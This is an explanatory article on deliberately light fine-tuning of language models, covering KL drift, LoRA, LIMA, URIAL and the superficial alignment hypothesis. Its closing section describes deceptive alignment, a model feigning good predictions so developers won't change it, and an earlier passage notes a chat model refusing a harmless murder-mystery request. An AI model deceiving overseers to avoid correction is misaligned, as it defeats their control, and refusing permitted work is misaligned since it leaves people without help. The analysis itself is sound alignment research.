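# Deliberately shallow fine-tuning to keep language models close to their pretrained distribution

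## What fine-tuning changes and how distance from the base model is measured

A large language model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, when developers train it to predict text using trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from the web, books and code. The resulting model is called the base model. Developers then train it further, on far less data, until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. This later training is called post-training or, more generally, fine-tuning. Deliberately shallow fine-tuning, or light fine-tuning, limits this later training so that the finished assistant stays close to the base model.

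Shallow fine-tuning is attractive because a base model gives varied outputs, often has well-calibrated probabilities and has many capabilities, and fine-tuning can damage all three. It is unclear whether developers should therefore fine-tune as little as they can, because a lightly trained model's good behaviour may be so fragile that a clever prompt, or a little more training, removes it.

Some people argue that a little fine-tuning is enough because pretraining already supplied the knowledge and later training mostly selects a format. They usually cite LIMA, a 2023 experiment with 1,000 training examples. Others want to stay close to the base model for safety, because they think a text predictor is easier to reason about than a heavily optimised agent. Critics of both views reply that light fine-tuning leaves the model's behaviour easy to shift. A fourth group thinks the choice of training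 data matters more than the amount of training.

### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the result with a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it is extending a pattern, while an instruction-tuned model answers "Paris". The base model already gave that answer some probability, and fine-tuning increased it.

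Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective and swaps the text for example conversations. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights and y_{<t} for the response tokens before position t. Developers normally leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions. A token that the model already expected with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. So a response in an unfamiliar style costs more than one the model might have written itself, even when both are correct.

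In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores responses so that a larger gap in score means a more confident preference. In reinforcement learning (RL), the language model then generates responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well and lowers the probability of those that score badly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can supply the reward.

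SFT and RL also differ in where the responses come from. RL uses on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the model as it is being trained. Off-policy data come from other sources, such as human writers, a stronger model or an old dataset. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) points out that ordinary SFT is off-policy, because the model learns to continue answers from another source but later has to continue its own. Lambert notes that in preference training, people also call data on-policy if an earlier checkpoint of the same model wrote it.

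Fine-tuning datasets have grown a lot. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for SFT and 31,000 prompts for RL. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, used about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Fine-tuning on a thousand examples would now be well outside normal practice.

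### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although it is often called one.

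Suppose only three tokens can follow a prompt. The base model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tuned model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Token | Base | Tuned | Term in KL(base‖tuned) | Term in KL(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.235 | 0.376 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.330 | −0.110 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.139 | −0.069 |
| Sum | | | about 0.23 nats | about 0.20 nats |

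Entropy, which measures how spread out a single distribution is, falls from about 1.03 nats to 0.64, so the tuned model has become more predictable as well as different. A model can also move away from the base model without becoming more predictable. For example, swapping the probabilities of A and C would change the distribution but leave its entropy the same.

The two directions give similar values here, but they differ more when the tuned model almost eliminates an option. If the tuned model instead gives 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001, KL(base‖tuned) rises to about 0.95 while KL(tuned‖base) reaches only 0.29. KL(base‖tuned) is sensitive to outputs that the base model would have produced but the tuned model almost never will. KL(tuned‖base) is more affected by outputs that become likely after tuning but had low probability under the base model.

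Researchers use both directions of KL divergence. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a paper on teaching models to admit ignorance, reports KL(base‖tuned) averaged over the tokens of each question and answer. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) adds a KL(tuned‖base) penalty to SFT. RL recipes mostly use that direction too, because it is easy to estimate from the responses the model is already generating. Drift figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The figures also depend on the prompts used, because a model can change a lot on chemistry questions and hardly at all on poetry.

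KL divergence also grows with response length because it adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.04 nats per token comes to 8 nats over 200 tokens. *TMS* (2026), a paper on SFT with a model's own earlier outputs, proves that if a task is scored from 0 to 1, the expected score cannot change by more than the average over prompts of √(2·KL(tuned‖base)), with the divergence taken over whole responses. This bound is useful only when the tuned model is very close to the base model. At 0.02 nats, the bound is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats, it is 1, which rules nothing out, and a 200-token response reaches 0.5 nats at an average of just 0.0025 nats per token.

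The change in a model's weights tracks its behaviour badly, though it seems a more direct measure. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama models on factual questions and then restored the most-changed weights to their pretrained values. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without harming performance, and sometimes improved it. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of weight change during training and found that none differed noticeably between runs that badly damaged a model's earlier abilities and runs that did not.

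### Ways to keep fine-tuning light

Prompting alone changes no weights. The developer puts instructions or a few sample exchanges before the user's question, and the base model continues the pattern.

If the developer does train, the obvious controls are the number of examples, the number of epochs (complete passes over the data) and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. SFT already uses a lower learning rate than pretraining. Lambert gives peak rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for its SFT. At a fixed batch size, the number of updates depends on both the number of examples and the number of epochs. In batches of ten, 1,000 examples repeated for 50 epochs make 5,000 updates, the same number as 50,000 examples seen once.

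Another approach is to train fewer parameters. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a frozen matrix W₀, LoRA computes

$$y = W_0x + BAx$$

where A maps the input down to r numbers, B maps those back up to full size, and r, the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a rank of 64, A and B together hold about 524,000 weights, against 16.8 million in the original, or roughly 3%. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, explains, so at the first step the adapter adds nothing and the model is exactly the base model. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀ and run the model at no extra cost.

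A small adapter may still change a model's behaviour substantially. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across nine models and four commercial datasets. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons. LoRA restricts the form of the weight change, but it recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss while training 3.1–12.6% as many parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times higher than for full fine-tuning.

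A KL penalty puts a price on drift itself. In RL, the developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the reward, π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the price. There is a catch for anyone who wants to stay near the base model. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty limits further movement from that point and does nothing about the distance that SFT has already covered. Some recipes drop the penalty altogether, including the RL stage for Olmo 3's reasoning model.

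### Three things that "shallow" can mean

"Shallow" fine-tuning can mean little training, a small change in the output distribution, or a change confined to the first few tokens of a response. People switch between these meanings, but a model can be shallow in one sense and deep in another.

Fine-tuning on a few examples can still change a model a great deal. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Olmo 3 on worked reasoning examples while holding the number of updates fixed. With 400 examples repeated for 128 epochs, the model beat the same model trained once on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The 400-example run was very light by number of examples, but it used as many updates as any other run in the study. By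 32 epochs, the model's top prediction matched every token they checked in the training responses, and its predictions on unseen examples had become more confident. They did not measure KL divergence, so how far the model moved can only be inferred, but a model that has memorised its training set has clearly moved. Oddly, repetition damaged general knowledge less than the same number of updates on fresh examples.

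Ye and colleagues measured divergence from the pretrained model as they added fine-tuning examples. Divergence first fell, so the smallest training set did not give the model closest to the original. Past a threshold it rose sharply, most of all when the examples covered facts the model barely knew.

Averages can hide a change confined to the opening tokens. Researchers call this "shallow alignment", though "early-token alignment" is less ambiguous. For example, safety training might teach a model to open its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal, but leave its behavior after the opening almost unchanged. If the divergence from the base model is 2 nats at each of the first three tokens and 0.01 at each of the next 197, the average is about 0.04 nats per token. A developer who looked only at that average could not distinguish this model from one that had shifted slightly everywhere,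 but a user who got past the first three tokens would be talking to something very like the base model. Heavy training could produce this pattern if every example taught the same opening, while a few hundred examples written entirely in lower case might alter nearly every token of every response.

### What fine-tuning can cost

Output diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure it by the probability that two independent samples are the same. In the three-token example, this probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 for the base model and 0.66 for the tuned one. The effective number of choices is one divided by this probability, and it drops from about 2.6 to 1.5. They also prove that the gap between two models' probabilities is at most the square root of the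 KL divergence between the models. Here the gap is 0.28 and the limit is about 0.48, so a small KL divergence limits the loss of diversity, but only loosely.

Long responses almost never match word for word, so researchers measure how similar they are. Karouzos and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt and convert each into a vector that represents its meaning. They measure semantic diversity as the average distance between these vectors. They also count distinct word sequences, estimate how often responses contradict one another, and compute an effective number of dissimilar responses. These measures can give different results because 16 responses can express the same idea in different words.

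Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. The confidence can be the probability that the model assigns to its answer or a figure that it states in words, and the two may differ. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence and computes

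$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are correct and conf(b) is their average confidence. Say a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A low ECE does not make a model useful, because one that reports 60% confidence in everything and is right 60% of the time scores a perfect zero. (Skobelev and colleagues also use "miscalibrated" for a model whose diversity differs from that of its target population, which is a separate matter.)

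Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance on every question solves 10% of them on the first try and about 81% within 16 tries. A model that always solves the same 30% and never the rest scores 30% on both. The second model is better for someone who asks once, but the first is more useful to anyone who can generate many answers and check them. Losing diversity therefore makes a model less capable for that use.

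Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier capabilities after training on something new. Joshi and colleagues measure it as the drop in average accuracy across nine categories, including coding, general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. A lower score could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that it has become worse at producing it on request, and they leave open which is true. Studies also disagree about how well drift predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) treats KL(base‖tuned) on the new task as a reliable predictor, while *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52.

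## The view that a little fine-tuning is enough

The argument for stopping fine-tuning early rests on what *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If fine-tuning only makes a helpful answer the default among the continuations a base model can already give, a small set of good examples should be enough, because choosing a format takes far less information than learning a subject such as chemistry.

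### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, tested this on the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model at the time. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 highly rated answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 tasks from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference training or RL.

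LIMA was trained for 15 epochs in batches of 32, while the learning rate fell from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. Its developers then picked a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs by reading its responses to 50 held-out prompts. That checkpoint had received roughly 160 to 310 updates, so LIMA's fine-tuning used few updates as well as few examples. They chose by hand because perplexity, the usual automatic measure, was misleading. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well, and it rose on held-out Stack Exchange answers as training went on, even though the model's own responses improved. They did not measure KL divergence, but the checkpoint that best predicted human writing was clearly not the best assistant.

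Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses on 300 test prompts with those of other systems, as they stood in April 2023. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because it and LIMA started from the same base model. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA, even though Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples.

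Further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested why. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the grade by about 0.5 points. Training on varied questions also worked better than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. But using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is a small test of conversation. LIMA's training examples contained no back-and-forth dialogue, and in 6 of 10 live conversations the model stopped following the user's request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The model probably already had the ability to hold a conversation and needed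 to be shown when to use it, since 30 dialogues seem too few to teach it.

LIMA was weaker on safety, and its training set had 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a harmful request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues also warned that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response.

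### Prompting a base model instead

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of alignment token by token. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and preceding tokens, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results. The tokens whose rankings changed most were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words used in refusals. For a question whose answer was "Chihuahua", the base model already ranked the breed's name and size first. The differences were largest at the start of a response, a pattern called early-token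 alignment.

This way of counting understates the change, because two models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in which whole responses they would write. In a 200-token response, 7.8% is about 16 tokens. The base model never has to produce them, because at every position it is given what the chat model has already written. If the base model gave each of those 16 tokens a probability of 0.05, its chance of writing all of them unaided would be about 1 in 10²¹.

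Lin and colleagues next dropped training altogether. Their method, URIAL, precedes the user's question with a fixed 1,011-token prompt that describes how an assistant should behave and gives three sample answers. The samples follow the style people like from ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. On 1,000 test instructions, graded from 1 to 5 by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, against 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. The base Llama 2 70B also beat its chat version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama 2 7B scored below its chat version, 4.33 to 4.47. These results seemed to fit the hypothesis well, with better pretraining leaving less for fine-tuning to do.

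The pattern did not hold for later models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran the same prompt on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 scores a model's first answer and its follow-up answer out of 10.

| Model | Prompted base, first answer | Prompted base, follow-up | Official tuned version, first answer | Official tuned version, follow-up |
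|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, prompting beat fine-tuning for the two older models, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested, but lost by at least a point for the two stronger ones. Companies had improved their post-training in the meantime, so differences between the base models may not explain the wider gap. Still, the gap means that better pretraining had not made post-training redundant.

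Some of the gap on follow-ups arose because the prompt contained no two-turn conversations. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data, using from 3 to 4,000 examples. With high-quality examples, the two methods were nearly equal on the first answer, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the follow-up.

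Zhao and colleagues also found that how well a prompted base model answers depends on the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer with no examples, against about 7.0 with URIAL. The prompted model stayed good under most other settings, but it got worse when Zhao and colleagues sampled from its full distribution at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The fine-tuned model still answered well at that setting. This matters to anyone who wants a base model for its variety, because that variety includes many unlikely tokens that spoil an answer, and a prompt does not reliably suppress them.

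### Where a small dataset stops helping

LIMA and URIAL both relied on people or language models judging which responses were good. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, mostly counted correct answers instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions, as far as each dataset went. Scores followed a power law,

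$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.58. A law like this has to fail eventually, because no score can pass 100%, but the gains continued across the range they tested.

They also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. Style and formatting mistakes largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling with more data. This explains how LIMA's plateau and the power law can both hold, since a judge of general helpfulness immediately notices the format but may miss arithmetic mistakes.

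They showed that such a judge can strongly prefer the less accurate model. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA dataset and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. On multi-step factual questions, its preferences did match accuracy.

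A supporter of light fine-tuning could fairly reply that both models had 1,000 examples, so the difference came from the content of the data. The power law is also less clear than it looks, because every run lasted three epochs, so ten times the examples meant ten times the updates. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and found that repeating a small dataset can beat a single pass over a large one. Part of the benefit that Raghavendra and colleagues credit to more examples may therefore come from longer training, though that is little reason to train less.

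In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the boldest claim for small datasets in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 worked solutions, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same model on 100,000 examples from a standard dataset lowered the score to 6.5%. But the model was already instruction-tuned, so the 817 examples came on top of a great deal of earlier post-training. The older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, fine-tuned on the same examples, reached only 10.0%. They credit Qwen2.5's richer pretraining for the difference, which is plausible, but the two models also had different post-training, so the comparison cannot separate the causes. The dataset also took a lot of work to produce, since they filtered tens of millions of problems and used stronger reasoning models to help write the solutions.

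Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. The base model then answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of two-step questions, such as naming the father of a singer in the news. A version that they had first fine-tuned on multi-step questions, with no new facts, scored 81% and 55%. When they put the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of two-step questions and the fine-tuned version answered 71%. So the earlier fine-tuning had improved how the model used information, including information in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues could accept some of this, since they said only that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining, but these gains go well beyond choosing a format.

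### How much is only style?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the part of alignment that only restyles text. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, and a final matrix turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model and trained only an addition to the final matrix:

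$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W)\,f_b(x)$$

Here f_b(x) is the base model's vector for the text x, W_b is its original matrix and ΔW is the part they trained. They adjusted ΔW to minimise the KL divergence from the chat model's next-token probabilities to those of the modified base model. The modified model can learn to open with "To find the total" where the base model would have written a heading, but training ΔW cannot change how the model combines the words it has read. They call what ΔW captures "superficial knowledge".

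For Llama 2 7B, the results were as follows.

| Test | Base | Trained on LIMA data | URIAL prompt | Final matrix only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 3.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 42% | 41% | 66% | 68% |
| ToxiGen, toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench, harmful responses (lower is better) | 66% | 84% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

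Restyling was enough to match the chat model on toxicity and harmful requests, but not on mathematics or on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, it recovered 58% of the gain on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 78% on TruthfulQA. Training on the LIMA data made the model slightly worse than the base on both safety tests, so even if safe behaviour is a matter of style, 1,000 mostly harmless examples may not teach it.

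One of their examples shows the missing part. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The modified base model set out all three amounts in neat steps, just as the chat model did, but then gave the total as $894 instead of $694. At the first digit, the base model's most likely token was 8 and the chat model's was 6. In a count like Lin and colleagues', this would be one changed token in a long response, even though it determined whether the answer was right.

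The experiment is limited as evidence for light training because the teacher was the full chat model, which had already learned the right behaviour through heavy training. Chen and colleagues showed that much of the result fits in the final matrix, but not that a little training would have produced it. The matrix is not small either, with about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

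By this point, people were calling fine-tuning superficial because it needed few examples, changed few weights, or could be replaced by a prompt. Their critics mostly focused on accuracy. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposed measuring all of these in bits.

They start by defining a task T, which consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a function that scores each answer. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

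$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from nothing would have to be very long, because it would need to contain everything required to read English and plan a solution. The next step is to let the program use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

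The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task. If C(T_δ | θ) is at most b bits, the model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them with a small b and a high δ.

No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work. Each gives an upper limit on the true minimum. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them when they run, and some contain a LoRA adapter. The programs compress text using the model itself, so an example's compressed length is essentially its SFT loss in bits. Examples close to what the model would have written therefore take up little space.

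They tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 on school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation and IFEval, a set of instructions that a computer can check, such as answering without commas. Before adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Most of that length was probably the Python script, since the scripts for prompting alone take 3,704 bits. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%. On translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

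Base models needed much more to reach their best scores. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) on GSM8K and 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3 megabytes) on IFEval. The pretrained SmolLM3 levelled off on GSM8K only at 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes). For the post-trained versions, anything beyond about 10⁴ bits (just over a kilobyte) made little difference. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K.

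The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably far too high. It is about the size of the model's 3 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the GSM8K training data at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training run should in principle need about 4 megabytes. The drop after post-training is also hard to interpret, because both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. Their pretrained checkpoints also come from the end of the first training stage, so the comparison includes the effect of mid-training, an extra stage of training on selected text before post-training.

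Their result gives the hypothesis considerable support. With a strong base model, a few hundred bytes can produce most of the attainable performance on a task that would otherwise need an enormous program. The result also answers one of the objections from Chen and colleagues. Changing only the final matrix is a poor way to adapt a model, because it takes long programs and yields low scores, so its failure does not rule out a short program of another kind.

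The critics' main point, that performance does not saturate after a handful of examples, still stands. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept it and build it into their definition through δ. They also found that post-training has a substantial effect, and SmolLM3's was extensive, using 37.5 billion unique tokens. Their new version of the hypothesis is more precise but harder to refute, because they set no cut-off for a small b or a high δ. Program length also doesn't measure how far a model drifts from its pretrained distribution. A very short prompt can change almost everything a model writes, and a short program may train a model for a long time on the few examples it contains.

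### Abilities that pretraining did not supply

This view assumes that the base model already has most of the ability. But fine-tuning now uses so much data that it can supply some of the ability itself, rather than only bringing out what is already there. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained models from random weights, without pretraining, on about 100 billion tokens of SFT data. LIMA's chosen checkpoint was fine-tuned on 4 to 8 million. Their 14-billion-parameter model solved 51% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench V5, against 60.3% for the same architecture with full pretraining and the same SFT.

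Even with full pretraining, models trained on mathematics did badly at code, and vice versa. Mathematics and programming contests also need less knowledge of the world than most of what people ask an assistant. The experiment shows that a very large amount of post-training can create an ability, but not that post-training works this way when pretraining has already supplied the ability.

A small amount of fine-tuning seems unable to teach a model a skill it didn't learn in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had never learned to correct mistakes because it was pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions. LoRA could not add the skill afterwards, and full fine-tuning added it only when run for about as long as pretraining.

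Researchers have therefore started asking which case a given model and task fall into. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making behaviours the model can already produce more reliable from extending the range of behaviours it can produce. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests testing for this before training by sampling many complete answers and checking each component skill separately. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models performed every component skill reliably but gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the skills fixed this. Light training should work best when the model already produces good answers some of the time.

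### From "enough" to "better"

If the hypothesis is completely right about chat, and 1,000 examples make as good an assistant as a million, then the other 999,000 are unnecessary, but they may also be harmless. Showing that less training is better would require training the same base model lightly and heavily, matching the two versions for usefulness, and then comparing their variety, calibration and remaining abilities.

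Neither LIMA nor URIAL came with a test like that, though Lin and colleagues offer a few individual cases. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral 7B with the URIAL prompt correctly said yes, while the fine-tuned version said no. The chat version of Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. A different dataset of the same size might have avoided both failures.

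Light fine-tuning is cheaper, and for many developers that is reason enough to use it. But it would save just as much if the resulting model were far from the base model, so the saving is not an argument for staying close. More training may also bring improvements that barely show up in a preference test on ordinary prompts, such as safe responses to the 4 in 10 malicious requests that LIMA handled badly.

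## The safety argument for staying close to the base model

Some alignment researchers see a safety reason, separate from cost, to stay close to the base model. They think a base model only predicts text and has no goals of its own. If light fine-tuning preserves this, the assistant should be easier to understand and steer than an agent, which chooses actions for their effects on the world.

### Why prediction might be a safe goal

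*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument at length. It treats a language model as a predictive model of the world. To predict web pages well, a model has to represent the people and events behind them, as well as the process that turned the world into training data, including which sites a crawler visited and what a filter removed. The paper calls this process the model's "camera". A prompt works like an observation through the camera. Given the first half of a news report, the model infers what sort of world would contain it and predicts the rest.

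An ideal predictor is also myopic. It makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never picks an early word to make later words easier to predict. It might write out a plan to take over a company if it were predicting a character with such a plan, but it would have no plan itself.

Good predictions don't prove that a model is only a predictor. An agent with other aims might also predict text well during training so that its developers don't change it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is less likely to cause this than other kinds of training, mainly because prediction is a simple goal.

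Suppose training favours the simplest internal design that scores well. A model that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences has to encode what people want, which is complicated even for a system that knows a lot about the world. A deceptive model could encode a short goal, such as making paperclips, and work out that pleasing people helps achieve it, so its design might be simpler. With next-token prediction, this advantage mostly disappears, because nearly all the complexity lies in understanding the world, which both designs need, and the goal of predicting the next token adds almost none.

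They also give two reasons that don't rely on simplicity. First, knowing that it is an AI in training barely helps a model predict most web text, so situational awareness, which deception requires, should develop late. Second, the pretraining loss only measures next-token prediction, while deception is useful only to a model with goals about later outcomes.

The simplicity argument is the weaker part of the case. A predictor has to encode how its data was collected, such as which websites and years are included, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that this could make a deceptive design competitive again. It isn't obvious why "the text this crawler collected" should be a much simpler target than "the answers these raters liked". The arguments about situational awareness and myopia avoid this problem, but they apply to pretraining and may not hold after RL. A model already needs some capacity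 for long-term planning to predict people, because people plan, and RL could train it to use that capacity directly.

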